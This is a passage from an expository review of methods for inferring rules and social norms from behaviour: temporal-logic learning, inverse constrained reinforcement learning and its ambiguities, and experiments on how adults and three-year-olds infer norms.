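An execution labeled bad counts heavily against any rule that would have accepted it. It helps much less in choosing among the rules that reject it, because the label does not identify the mistake. A rule with N clauses has 2ᴺ possible combinations of satisfied and broken clauses, and all but one of them are failures.

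Shah and colleagues tested learning from labeled examples on simulated air-combat exercises. An expert acting as mission commander judged 24 runs against three objectives. The program learned from 18 runs at a time and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six. With the chain prior, its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) were 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88. Neural networks scored between 0.48 and 0.53, but they were a weak baseline because they had mostly learned to predict the more common outcome every time.

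Even with labeled runs, the program still learned coincidences as requirements. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. When Shah and colleagues trained the program on all 24 runs, its rule for that objective also required shooting down 75% of the enemy and releasing the strike aircraft's weapons, both of which had often happened in runs that met the objective.

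### Adding an explanation

A host can settle the question without a fourth demonstration by saying that the cup can go down at any time. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, built a tool called Janaka that uses such remarks. They point out that if p holds at each of three steps, the record fits "always p", "eventually p" and "p for the first three steps". Most programs choose the shortest formula that fits, whereas Janaka also uses the designer's explanation of the behavior.

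A language model (ChatGPT 4.0 in the reported tests) reads the demonstrations and an English description, then proposes five formulas. The tool scores how well each one fits the demonstrations. If none is good enough, it blanks out parts of the best ones and uses an optimization program to fill the gaps and improve the fit. In one example, the description was that users who log in always stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. The language model wrote "eventually" instead of "always". The repair corrected this, but the final formula still differed slightly from the original.

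Gupta and colleagues ran 17 case studies and judged that the final formula adequately expressed the intended rule in 16. The repair step improved 12 of the language model's formulas. Given demonstrations without descriptions, the language model had trouble producing useful formulas, and the optimization program, starting from an empty template, found none in the time allowed. The language model did better with descriptions alone, and adding demonstrations improved its formulas in 10 cases and left 3 the same.

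These conditions are favorable because Gupta and colleagues started from the true formula, generated the demonstrations from it and wrote the description to match. A real host's explanation may be incomplete or wrong. The researchers also graded the formulas by hand. In one case the repair nearly tripled the fit to the demonstrations but lowered the grade from 3.75 to 2.5 out of 5, so a formula that fits the demonstrations better can be a worse version of the rule.

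### Using the demonstrator's effort

Another way to tell a rule from an accident is to check whether following it made the demonstration less efficient. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that demonstrators try to keep some quantity low, such as the length of their path, while obeying a temporal logic formula. The method uses only successful demonstrations, because asking someone to spill drinks or crash a robot to provide a bad example can be unsafe.

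The program proposes a formula and then searches for a lower-cost path that satisfies it. If the demonstrator's cost is more than 1 + δ times the cost of the path it finds, the formula must be missing something, so the program adds that path to its list of bad examples and tries again. The number δ sets how far the demonstrator may be from the best possible cost.

In one test, a simulated robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From one demonstration, the program learned that the mug comes before the coffee machine, but not that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because that order was also the most efficient. In a second floor plan, the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, and from both demonstrations the program learned the full rule.

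The program also worked with two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, of a robot arm preparing a drink, with δ set to 0.7. It learned to press the faucet button before grasping the cup, and it ignored a region that both demonstrations had passed through, since passing through it took no extra effort. For a simulated drone inspecting a building, the program needed at least two demonstrations to find the right formula. With only one, it misclassified the building as a place to visit and one of the places to visit as an obstacle.

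This learner would not infer a fork-before-cup rule if the fork was just nearer. However, it also misses real rules that take no extra effort to follow. If serving a guest before oneself takes no extra steps, for example, the learner can explain it as the lowest-cost path. The tolerance for clumsy demonstrators makes this worse. With δ = 0.7, the learner's search for lower-cost paths finds a missing rule only if ignoring that rule would cut the path's cost by more than about 41%.

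### When the record itself may be wrong

All these learners assume that the sensors recorded what happened, but Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, allow for recording errors. They replace each recorded demonstration with a group containing every version that differs from it in at most k true-or-false readings. For two propositions over two steps and k = 1, the group has five members. The program then looks for the shortest formula that agrees with at least one member of each group, though it may get a set share of the groups wrong.

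Their main example was an air conditioner that must come on at the next step whenever a room is hot and occupied. In three of four tests, the program learned that whenever the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied. This formula leaves out the temperature and reverses the implication. The original rule requires cooling a hot, occupied room, but the learned formula only forbids cooling an empty one, so an air conditioner that never came on would satisfy it. In tests on six further formulas, the program recovered parts of the temporal structure in five, but none of the learned formulas matched the original exactly. The program still came closer to the originals than an existing one that treated the readings as accurate. Fahim and colleagues call the results preliminary.

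Tolerating faulty readings can also keep an accidental rule from being rejected. Suppose the cup-first demonstration shows the cup alone on the table for only one recorded step. Changing that reading makes the fork and cup appear together, which satisfies "no cup until the fork". With k = 1, the demonstration no longer counts against the rule.

### A task rule and a norm

A task rule describes what counts as doing a job properly, and it applies to people only while they are doing that job. Someone who isn't setting the table can ignore the rule about plates. A norm applies even to people who don't care about the result.

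Clauses in the learned formula can have different sources. The large plate probably has to go down before the small one because they are stacked. Putting the fork before the spoon was probably a habit. People might keep their hands away from the centerpiece to prevent an accident, or because the host would resent their reaching near it. All of these clauses are written in the same notation, and nothing in the 71 demonstrations distinguishes them. It would help to see what happens when someone breaks each one. With the plates the person has to start again, with the fork nothing happens, and with the centerpiece somebody may object.

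Labels come closest to this kind of evidence, but an expert who labels a run a failure is judging the result. The label does not show whether others would blame the person or expect the same of everyone. Shah and colleagues could score their table rules only because they already knew the true rule. In a real household, the learned rule would have to match what the members expect of one another, which they may never have stated or fully agreed on.

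## Forbidden routes in a grid world: separating a constraint from the demonstrator's own goal

The table-setting programs recorded common habits as rules because they had no estimate of what people would have done anyway. A learner that knows the demonstrators' goal can estimate how someone who cares only about that goal would behave, then look for a constraint that explains why the demonstrators behave differently. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm starts with an MDP whose reward describes the known goal, and infers which states, actions or features (such as "on grass") the demonstrators must have treated as off limits.

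### Three routes to a café

Suppose three routes lead from a park gate to a café, and walkers want to get there quickly. The route across the lawn has a reward of −2, the gravel path −4 and the path round the pond −5. Scobee and Sastry use the path model from the taxi study, in which the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The three exponentials are 0.135, 0.018 and 0.007, which sum to 0.160. Without a norm, a walker crosses the lawn 84% of the time, takes the gravel path 11% and goes round the pond 4%.

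If a norm forbids the lawn, that route is excluded and the remaining exponentials add up to 0.025. The probability of the gravel path rises to 73% and that of the pond path to 27%. Each is 6.4 times as likely as before (0.160/0.025), so every walker who avoids the lawn multiplies the odds of a ban by 6.4. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.2 for the ban reaches 0.62 after one such walker and 0.91 after two.

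The evidence is strong because the lawn is tempting. If a norm forbade the pond path instead, each walker who avoided it would multiply the odds by only 1.04, and it would take 54 walkers to raise them tenfold. A norm against something that hardly anyone wants to do is therefore very hard to infer from behavior.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how carefully the observer thinks people choose. One detour multiplies the odds of a ban by 49 if the observer assumes walkers respond twice as strongly to differences in reward, and by 2.7 if it assumes they respond half as strongly.

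### Choosing what to forbid

Let C be a set of constraints and Z(C) the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths that C allows. The probability of N independent demonstrations is the product of their exp(reward) terms divided by Z(C)ᴺ. That product doesn't depend on C, so the best set of constraints is the one that makes Z(C) as small as possible while still allowing every demonstrated path. This set rules out as much as possible of what a self-interested agent would have done.

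Applied without limit, this rule forbids everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm therefore considers forbidding one state, action or feature at a time. It adds the constraint that removes the most probability, recalculates, and stops when the next addition would bring the predicted paths only slightly closer to the observed ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. For any number of constraints, this method removes at least 63% of the probability that the best possible set of that size would remove. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the trade-off between matching the observed paths and adding constraints with an explicit penalty for each constraint, and a designer has to choose the size of that penalty.

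The stopping rule doesn't prevent every mistake. Suppose only the lawn is off limits, and the first three walkers all take the gravel path, which will happen 39% of the time. Forbidding the pond path as well would reduce the divergence by 0.31, which exceeds Scobee and Sastry's preferred threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would wrongly forbid it. With ten walkers, the chance that all of them take the gravel path falls to 4%.

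A more serious difficulty for norms is that a single violation rules out a constraint. If one person runs across the lawn after a child, the algorithm can no longer infer that the lawn is off limits. Scobee and Sastry left this problem to future work, but a learner could handle it by allowing for occasional violations. If one walker in twenty ignores the norm where it exists, each crossing in the example divides the odds of a norm by 20, while each detour multiplies them by about 6.1, so two detours outweigh one crossing.

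### A grid and sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested their algorithm on a 9×9 grid in which an agent moved from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by the shortest route it could. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move, so its absence provided no evidence of a ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm's predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but it achieved this by adding many constraints that did not exist.

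In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle in the middle. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and used IRL to learn the volunteers' reward from recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle but marked only some of its squares, though these were enough to make the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that were free.

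Comparison with the empty room is a good way to separate a norm from self-interest. An observer who can watch the same people before a rule takes effect, or in a place where it does not apply, can learn their goals first, then look for the rule in how they behave when it applies. The comparison is less useful for norms that have applied everywhere for as long as anyone remembers.

The method does not distinguish norms from obstacles. Scobee and Sastry's example of constraints on a car includes a speed limit of 100 km/h, which is a law, and a maximum acceleration that the car's engine cannot exceed. Both explain why certain behavior never appears, but the speed limit is the only one that others expect the driver to respect and that the driver can break.

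### Learning constraints with a neural network

Checking every state works on a small grid but not for a robot with many joints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of candidates with a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The program trains a policy to earn as much of the known reward as it can within the limits set by the network. It then compares the policy's paths with the demonstrators', lowers the number for steps that only the policy takes, and trains the policy again. An extra term in the training objective pulls all the numbers toward 1, so that the network forbids no more than necessary. In their tests, the learned constraints carried over to agents with different bodies or rewards.

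The paper illustrates the method with two bridges. In a simulator, the lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but in reality a lion sits on it, so the demonstrator takes the upper bridge. The program infers that agents should avoid the lower bridge, but not the reason. This is enough to keep a robot away from the lion. Someone trying to learn the local norms would also need the reason, because people might avoid a bridge to stay safe or because it is reserved for mourners.

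While learning, this program tries policies that may break the constraint, which is a poor way to learn rules in a real community. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only demonstrations that obey the constraint. Like the drink-making program in the previous section, theirs assumes that the demonstrator would have earned more reward if she could, so it looks for points where a small change to her path would have earned more. A walker's path shows where the boundary runs if she follows the edge of a lawn when cutting the corner would be quicker, but it shows very little if she passes twenty meters away. The program also simulates such improvements and treats them as probable violations. In simulated robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues report safer behavior from less data than with earlier methods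 that learn from a fixed set of recordings. The inference depends on the demonstrator choosing well, so if she took the longer path only because she was daydreaming, the program would still put a boundary there.

### A private dislike that fits as well

Now suppose the park has no norm about the lawn, but one walker hates wet grass so much that crossing it lowers her reward by an extra 10. The lawn route is then worth −12 to her.

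| Route | Probability with no norm | Probability if a norm forbids the lawn | Probability with a strong dislike of the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 84.4% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Gravel path | 11.4% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Pond path | 4.2% | 26.9% | 26.9% |

She would cross the lawn about once in 4,000 trips. After a thousand detours, the odds would favor the ban over the dislike by a factor of only 1.3, and a stronger dislike would remove even that difference. Constraint inference chooses the ban because the reward it assumes cannot include a dislike of grass. The method attributes whatever the assumed goal fails to explain to a constraint, including tastes, dangers, physical limits and the observer's errors about the goal. For example, if the walkers are out for exercise but the observer thinks they are in a hurry, the algorithm will infer a ban on the lawn.

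Putting a banknote on the lawn would again distinguish a fixed penalty from an absolute ban, but it would not show whether a person avoids the grass because of a wish or a norm. Someone may have made a private vow never to walk on grass under any circumstances, while most people who accept a norm about lawns would break it to help someone who had collapsed there.

### What behavior leaves open

Rewards are hard to infer even without constraints, as the example of a reward of zero everywhere showed. The noisy-choice model rules out that reward here, since a walker with no preferences would take each route a third of the time. From the frequencies 84%, 11% and 4%, an observer can work out that the lawn route is worth 2 more than the gravel path and 3 more than the pond path. The observer can't work out the rewards themselves, because adding 10 to all three would leave the frequencies unchanged.

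Observed routes don't determine the scale of the rewards either. A walker who responds twice as strongly to rewards half as large behaves the same way. So does one whose rewards are 2, 4 and 5 and who reliably tends toward the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that, in general, behavior alone does not determine both an agent's goals and its biases, and that a preference for simpler explanations does not settle the matter. An observer has to make assumptions about how people go wrong. A walker who avoids the lawn may be obeying a norm, may dislike grass, or may wrongly believe that the gravel path is shorter.

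Reward shaping is another source of ambiguity. Give every place in the park a score, and add to the reward of each step the score of the place it leads to minus the score of the place it leaves. If a bench has a score of 3 and everywhere else has 0, the walker gains 3 on reaching the bench and loses 3 on leaving it. Along any route from the gate to the café these additions cancel, apart from the café's score minus the gate's, which is the same for every route. The walker's choices are therefore identical with or without the extra rewards, and no amount of watching can show whether she likes the bench. (With discounting, the score of the next place has to be multiplied by γ.)

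This matters when the surroundings change. Suppose an IRL program assigns rewards to actions in particular places, and has recorded the bonus as a reward of 3 for stepping north from the spot just before the bench. Every step also carries a penalty of 1, so this one brings a net 2. If a fence later blocks the way, a robot maximizing the learned reward would push against it forever, collecting 2 each time.

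*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the problem is general. Even if the transition probabilities may change only by an arbitrarily small amount, there are two altered environments such that the only rewards that carry over to both, for every level of strictness of the constraints, are the true reward and the true reward plus a constant. IRL with no restriction on the form of the reward can return many others, so what it learns may fail in an environment only slightly different from the one where the observer watched. The paper also shows that limiting the learner to a suitable class of rewards solves the problem. In the park, a class in which only distance counts would exclude the bench bonus, but someone would have to know that only distance counts.

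### Several errands and several people

With a single errand, a constraint that forbids everything except the demonstrated route fits perfectly. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. A second errand takes people through parts of the park that they had no reason to visit on the first, which shows that those parts are allowed. If the lawn lies on the shortest route for both errands and nobody crosses it, the evidence for a constraint there is stronger. The method learns through a game in which one side proposes a constraint and the other finds the best policy that respects it.

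Watching one walker on several errands helps separate a constraint from a goal, but it doesn't separate a shared constraint from a private dislike, because a walker who hates wet grass avoids it on every errand. To tell those two apart, the observer needs to watch people with different tastes.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tested this on a 6×6 grid with patches of grass, rock and impassable water. One type of simulated demonstrator preferred grass and the other rock. Their program, MOCI, received 20 unlabeled paths, ten from each type. It alternates between estimating which type produced each path, fitting a reward for each type, and adding constraints that make all the paths more likely.

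MOCI marked the water as forbidden and recovered the two opposite preferences, but it also marked several ordinary squares as forbidden that nobody had visited. The researchers warned that setting the threshold for adding a constraint too low would make the program forbid squares that the demonstrators merely disliked. The fitted rewards show the same ambiguity, because both types got a negative weight for water, so the output treats avoiding water both as a shared ban and as a private dislike of each type.

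The benefit of modeling two types of people was small. Over 50 repetitions, MOCI scored 0.907 on a combined measure of how many forbidden squares it found and how many of its finds were correct, compared with 0.891 when it assumed that everyone had the same preferences. The spread between repetitions was much larger than this difference. Its error was about a tenth of that of two earlier constraint learners, but the one-type version did nearly as well, so most of that advantage probably came from elsewhere. The researchers also had to tell the program how many types there were. (Other models infer a norm from many agents by putting a prior on it.)

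When people act together, the ways others accommodate someone are also evidence of that person's constraints. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, studied pairs of simulated robots carrying an object, one of which had a hidden limit, such as a joint that could turn only so far. If the limited robot never makes a certain movement, it may be unable to, or the task may not have required it. Its partner's compensation can also hide the limit from anyone who watches only the limited robot. The program therefore scores each of the 172 to 2,665 possible limits, depending on the setting, by how well that limit predicts both robots' actions. Ye and colleagues report that a new helper using these estimates coordinated almost as well as one that knew the true limits.

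People accommodate norms in a similar way. Someone who always declines meat may not like it, but if every host in the neighborhood cooks a separate dish for him, they probably think he ought not to eat meat.

### Is a constraint just a reward?

Anwar and colleagues' program enforces its constraint by subtracting a penalty, λ times the predicted amount of violation, from the reward, and adjusting λ until violations almost disappear. The final policy maximizes an ordinary reward with a penalty in it. The program runs three nested searches, for the constraint, for λ and for the policy.

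Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a separate search for λ is unnecessary, because a learner free to choose any cost for each state can choose one that is already λ times as large. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL in which part of the reward is known and the learner infers the penalty. *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post describing the work, says that the two problems are equivalent "under a broad class of constraint functions" and that the simpler version performed as well as or better than methods that solve the constrained problem explicitly, at least in simulation.

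On the errand that the observer watched, a penalty of 10 seems to do the job of a ban, since a walker who hates wet grass and a walker under a ban behave alike. The two differ when the learner has a new goal. A delivery robot that learned the penalty of 10 will cross the lawn if its new job makes crossing save 15 more than before. A robot that learned "keep off the lawn" as a constraint would recompute λ for the new job, raising the penalty to 25 to keep crossings as rare as one in 4,000 trips. A constraint, in this sense, is a penalty whose size the learner resets for each task.

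Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* whether a learner can embed the constraint in the reward and use a classic IRL algorithm. They found that doing so simplifies inference, but the result generalizes less well.

So the distinction is mainly about what stays fixed when circumstances change. For a robot that must never hit a pedestrian, the set of forbidden states should stay fixed, and the penalty should grow with the temptation to enter them. Human norms often match neither a fixed penalty nor an absolute constraint. A medical emergency justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend, but a very good television program does not, however much the person would enjoy it. A fixed penalty would permit staying home for the program if the enjoyment were great enough, and an absolute constraint would rule out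 going to the hospital. To predict such cases, a learner must know which kinds of reason can override the norm, and demonstrations in which nothing important is at stake contain no information about that.

### Norms that apply only in some contexts

Many norms apply only in some contexts. A household robot should not walk in on someone in the bathroom, but it can enter the kitchen freely. Guo, Wang and colleagues built a model for such norms in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*.

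In this model, each norm has its own reward function, and so does the agent's task. An activation function takes the current state and context as input and assigns each reward a share of the total weight. IRL learns both the rewards and the activation function from demonstrations. For example, with one norm for privacy and one for cleaning, the weight could shift to privacy whenever someone is in the bathroom.

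Guo and colleagues could have used ordinary IRL and included the context in the state, but the number of states would have become very large. In one of their tests, a waiter on a 15×15 map heads for the kitchen, serves the nearest guest who wants something and avoids disturbing the others. With ten guests who each either want something or don't, there are 1,024 contexts, and combining them with the 225 positions gives 230,400 states. Their method instead solves one problem of 225 states for each reward function. Its running time grew linearly with the number of guests, while that of three standard IRL programs grew exponentially.

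After the waiter learned from 500 demonstrations, its behavior matched the expert's. In a harder test, a supply car had to follow a marathon runner and stop at a supply point only if the runner was resting there. With five supply points, the program learned when to help and when to keep away, but a Bayesian IRL program did not learn the difference.

The speed depends on assuming that the agent's actions never change the context, which excludes norms that people activate themselves, such as the duty to return something they chose to borrow. Guo and colleagues also assume that the demonstrators comply with the norms. And because each norm is a reward function, the method would give the same output for a waiter who approached thirsty guests only for the tips as for one who thought he owed them a drink.

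### Constraints on the order of events

Like the care robot's consent norm, "nobody eats until the host sits down" depends on what happened earlier, so a ban on places or actions cannot express it. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) combines the known-goal approach with temporal logic. It alternates between two steps. First, a genetic search looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that the policies trained so far violate as often as possible. Then it trains a new policy to earn the known reward while obeying that formula, and uses the new policy's paths in the next search.

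In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while always avoiding red regions, and avoiding blue ones until it had reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the program learned a formula with nearly the same structure and with distances close to the true ones (0.267 from blue, for example, where the true rule required 0.25). Cho and colleagues published one learned formula for each of the four tasks. On average, 7.8% of the paths that satisfied a learned formula broke the true rule. The rate was highest, at 18.5%, for a rule about visiting red, green and blue regions in that order.

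Cho and colleagues also tested the learned constraints in new environments with different layouts, surfaces or angles. Constraint learners that consider only the present state, and IRL methods that learn a reward, broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs there, with one exception, in which the robot often got stuck at the start. The new program did better on every task, but when it had to insert a peg into a hole tilted at an unfamiliar angle, it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs, mostly because of very small deviations. Cho and colleagues attribute part of this to their training method, which turns the formula into a penalty and lets the robot trade small violations for more reward.

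## An unreturned tray and dropped litter: how people tell a norm from a wish

Constraint inference cannot distinguish a walker who hates wet grass from one who obeys a ban, and people face the same ambiguity whenever they arrive somewhere new. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tried to work out how people resolve it.

Their example is a visitor in a foreign cafeteria with no signs. Someone carries a tray to a return point. This person may be following a norm about trays or may like returning them. A second person leaves without returning a tray, and a third loudly tells the second off. Tan and Ong propose that people think of a norm as a constraint shared by everyone in a situation, whereas a desire belongs to one person. An observer can then pool evidence about the norm from many people, but has to work out each person's desires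 separately.

### Three theories of how norms act

Their model has an actor, who may or may not comply with a possible norm, and a judge, who sees a violation and may react to it. It has five variables, each of which is either true or false:

- N: the norm exists.
- D₁: the actor wants to do the act, such as returning the tray.
- A₁: the actor does it.
- D₂: the judge wants it done.
- A₂: the judge tells the actor to do it.

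The judge's desire is there because someone might speak up just to get a table cleared.

Tan and Ong compared three theories people might hold about how norms, desires and behavior affect one another. In the full model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their behavior directly, for instance because they expect trouble if they break it. In the separate-effects model, norms and desires both affect behavior but not each other, which roughly matches Kant's distinction between duty and desire. In the desire-mediation model, a norm affects behavior only by changing what people want, as in Hume's view that only desires move people to act.

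The same act can mean different things under these theories. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to there being a norm against littering. If there is no norm, half of all people want to drop their paper. People who want to drop it do so 80% of the time and the others do so 10% of the time, so 45% of people litter.

If the norm only reduces the desire to litter, cutting the share of people who want to litter to 30%, then 31% litter where the norm exists. Seeing someone litter lowers the probability that it exists from 0.8 to 0.73. If the norm instead leaves desires alone but holds people back, so that 40% of those who want to litter do so and 2% of those who don't want to, then 21% litter and the probability drops to 0.65. If it does both, only 13% litter and the probability drops to 0.54. Seeing someone litter is stronger evidence against a norm that would prevent littering in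 more ways.

### Two vignettes and two hundred people

Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey notices without being seen. In the other, Avery drops a crumpled paper in the street and Darcy sees it. The tray story represented obligations, and the litter story represented prohibitions. They chose norms that are common but not universal so that participants' certainty could rise or fall.

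For each story, the researchers assigned every participant at random to one of five conditions, with 24 to 51 people in each:

| Condition | What participants judged |
|---|---|
| A | How likely the norm and each desire are, and how likely each desire is if the norm does or does not exist |
| B | How likely each act is, given the person's desire |
| C | How likely each act is, given the norm |
| D | How likely each act is, given both |
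| E | How likely the norm and the desires are after seeing the acts |

Tan and Ong took the probabilities in the models from the answers in conditions A to D. Each model then calculated what an observer should conclude from the acts, and they compared the results with the answers in condition E. Different people had answered in condition E, so a good match could not come from individuals being consistent with themselves.

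Conditions A and D also tested the theories directly. Participants judged that what people want depends on whether the norm exists, which contradicts the separate-effects model. They also judged that, for a given desire, the norm changes what people do, which contradicts the desire-mediation model. Both results held in both stories, and only the full model is consistent with them.

The correlations with condition E are less clear. Tan and Ong also tested a model with desires and no norm, and one with a norm and no desires.

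| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Separate effects | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In the litter story, the full model fits best. In the tray story, it fits worse than the two models that the direct tests had ruled out, and exactly as well as the desire-only model. Tan and Ong conclude that accurate inferences need both norms and desires, but the tray story does not show that.

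They suggest that participants differed in how much weight they gave to norms, and perhaps in which theory they held, so averaging blurs the differences between models. That is plausible, though it would also weaken the litter result. Averaged over both stories, the full model leads the separate-effects model by only 0.939 to 0.931. Participants in Condition E also gave only a handful of probabilities per story, and a correlation across so few averages can easily be high. The correlation would also be the same if all of a model's estimates were too high by the same amount.

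The choice of norms was also a problem, because many participants were already certain of the norm before anyone acted, and seeing someone comply could hardly make them surer. The questions stated the norm, so participants only had to judge it, whereas a visitor to a foreign cafeteria has to think of the rule first.

### Acting against one's wishes

In the litter story, the desire-mediation model gave the norm too high a probability after Avery littered, and again if Darcy then said nothing, because it attributed their behavior mainly to their desires. Tan and Ong suggest that prohibitions tend to conflict with desire, and that people see a norm as restraining someone whatever that person wants. A theory in which norms work only through desires cannot represent that kind of restraint.

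A person's behavior is better evidence of a norm when the norm conflicts with what they want. Suppose someone who wants to return a tray does so 90% of the time without a norm and 95% of the time with one. Seeing them return it multiplies the odds of a norm by less than 1.06. If someone who would rather not bother returns it 20% of the time without a norm and 70% with one, the same act multiplies the odds by 3.5. So an observer who sees a person return a tray and then learns that they love tidying should become less sure of the norm, since the desire already explains the act.

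This may not explain the difference between the two stories, because carrying a tray across a room is a chore, so that norm can also go against people's wishes. The experiment tested only one obligation and one prohibition, which also differ in setting and familiarity, so it cannot show that prohibitions in general are easier to infer.

### Three walkers, or one walker three times

The lawn example shows what it means for a norm to be shared. As before, the probability that the norm exists starts at 0.2, and walkers detour with probability 0.9 if it does. If it doesn't, the one in five walkers with a fixed dislike or habit still detour with probability 0.9, and the rest detour with probability 0.15.

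Three detours therefore have probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under the norm, whoever makes them. Without the norm, it matters a great deal whether they come from three people or one:

three different walkers: (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15)³ = 0.3³ = 0.027

one walker three times: 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.149

Without a norm, three strangers would each need a private reason to make a detour, which is unlikely, whereas one person needs only one reason for all three detours. So detours by three different people multiply the odds of a norm by 27 and raise its probability from 0.2 to 0.87. The same three detours by one person multiply the odds by only 4.9 and raise the probability to 0.55.

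If a fourth walker then crosses the grass, the odds that there is a norm fall by a factor of seven, and its probability drops to 0.49. A bystander may scold the walker, with probability 0.2 if there is a norm and 0.01 if there isn't. A scolding raises the probability of a norm to 0.95, and silence lowers it slightly, to 0.44. The crossing and the scolding together multiply the odds by about 2.9, nearly as much as another detour would have, so seeing someone scolded for a violation can leave an observer more confident than before that the norm exists.

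Participants in both of Tan and Ong's stories reasoned in this direction. They thought the norm less likely after the actor broke it and more likely again after the judge objected. This is their main evidence that people combine what different individuals do, although with one actor and one judge they could not test how people count a crowd. (Other researchers have used the same idea to infer several norms at once in simulated societies, and to train artificial agents on sanctions.)

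### Three-year-olds and a snail shell

Young children seem to need far less evidence. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. An adult rummaged in a bag, laughed in surprise at what she found, and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along the table with a piece of wood. A puppet that had been "asleep" then got the same result in a different way, by laying the wood on top of the shell and pushing. The researchers counted how often the children objected, such as by saying "Not like this!" or showing the puppet the adult's way.

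Sixteen children in each experiment saw the adult look at them, say "Look!" and demonstrate the action for them. Another sixteen saw a stranger at the next table do it on purpose without addressing them, and the rest saw the stranger do it by accident ("Oops!"). Each child watched four different tasks.

| Average number of tasks, out of four, in which children objected | Shown to the child | Done on purpose by a stranger | Done by accident |
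|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Second experiment | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The second experiment used junk from a trash bag, so that the objects themselves could not suggest a proper use. The children still objected more often after a deliberate act than after an accident, and how often they objected did not differ reliably between acts performed for them and acts they happened to see.

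Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" who infer norms that exist neither in the actor's mind nor in the culture. This calls for some caution, because most children let most of the puppet's actions pass. The researchers note that some may have been too shy to speak up, but they had already excluded the few children who never corrected or helped the puppet during a warm-up. An objection might also have meant "that isn't how she did it", since the count included children who demonstrated the action or told on the puppet without using words like "wrong" or "should". But the contrast with accidents shows that the children were not just correcting anything unfamiliar.

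Children may infer a norm partly because the act seems pointless. An observer who sees no goal that pushing a shell would serve has few explanations for it other than that this is how it is done. Schmidt and colleagues make a similar point, and don't claim that children see a norm behind every deliberate act.

### Unfamiliar groups

Tan and Ong suggested that later experiments use alien surroundings, where participants would not know the norms. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) did roughly this with animated shapes. In each of three experiments, 32 adults watched groups of five. Up to four members moved along the bottom of the screen, either in a straight line or by jumping, while the fifth did neither. Participants rated the probability of a norm before and after.

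One member moving in a straight line while the others stayed still raised the average probability above 0.5. When all four moved and some jumped, the judgments rose with the share who moved straight. In the third experiment, the average probability of a straight-line norm was 0.32 when one of the four followed it, 0.57 when two did, 0.75 when three did and 0.85 when all four did. Nothing in the animations showed disapproval of jumping, so participants saw only a regularity. They had been told that the questions concerned group norms, which may have encouraged them to interpret the regularity as a norm.

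Duan and colleagues compared Tan and Ong's three theories. This time the separate-effects model predicted the judgments best and the full model came second, while the desire-mediation model did not reliably predict them. Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement with Tan and Ong. One is that Tan and Ong showed a single person's behavior, and it is easier to tell whether a norm or a desire explains behavior when watching a group. The other is that people who have lived with a norm against littering for years may come to want what it requires, but nobody has had time to internalize a norm about moving in straight lines. Either could explain the results, but the task and the statistical test also changed, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of each difference.

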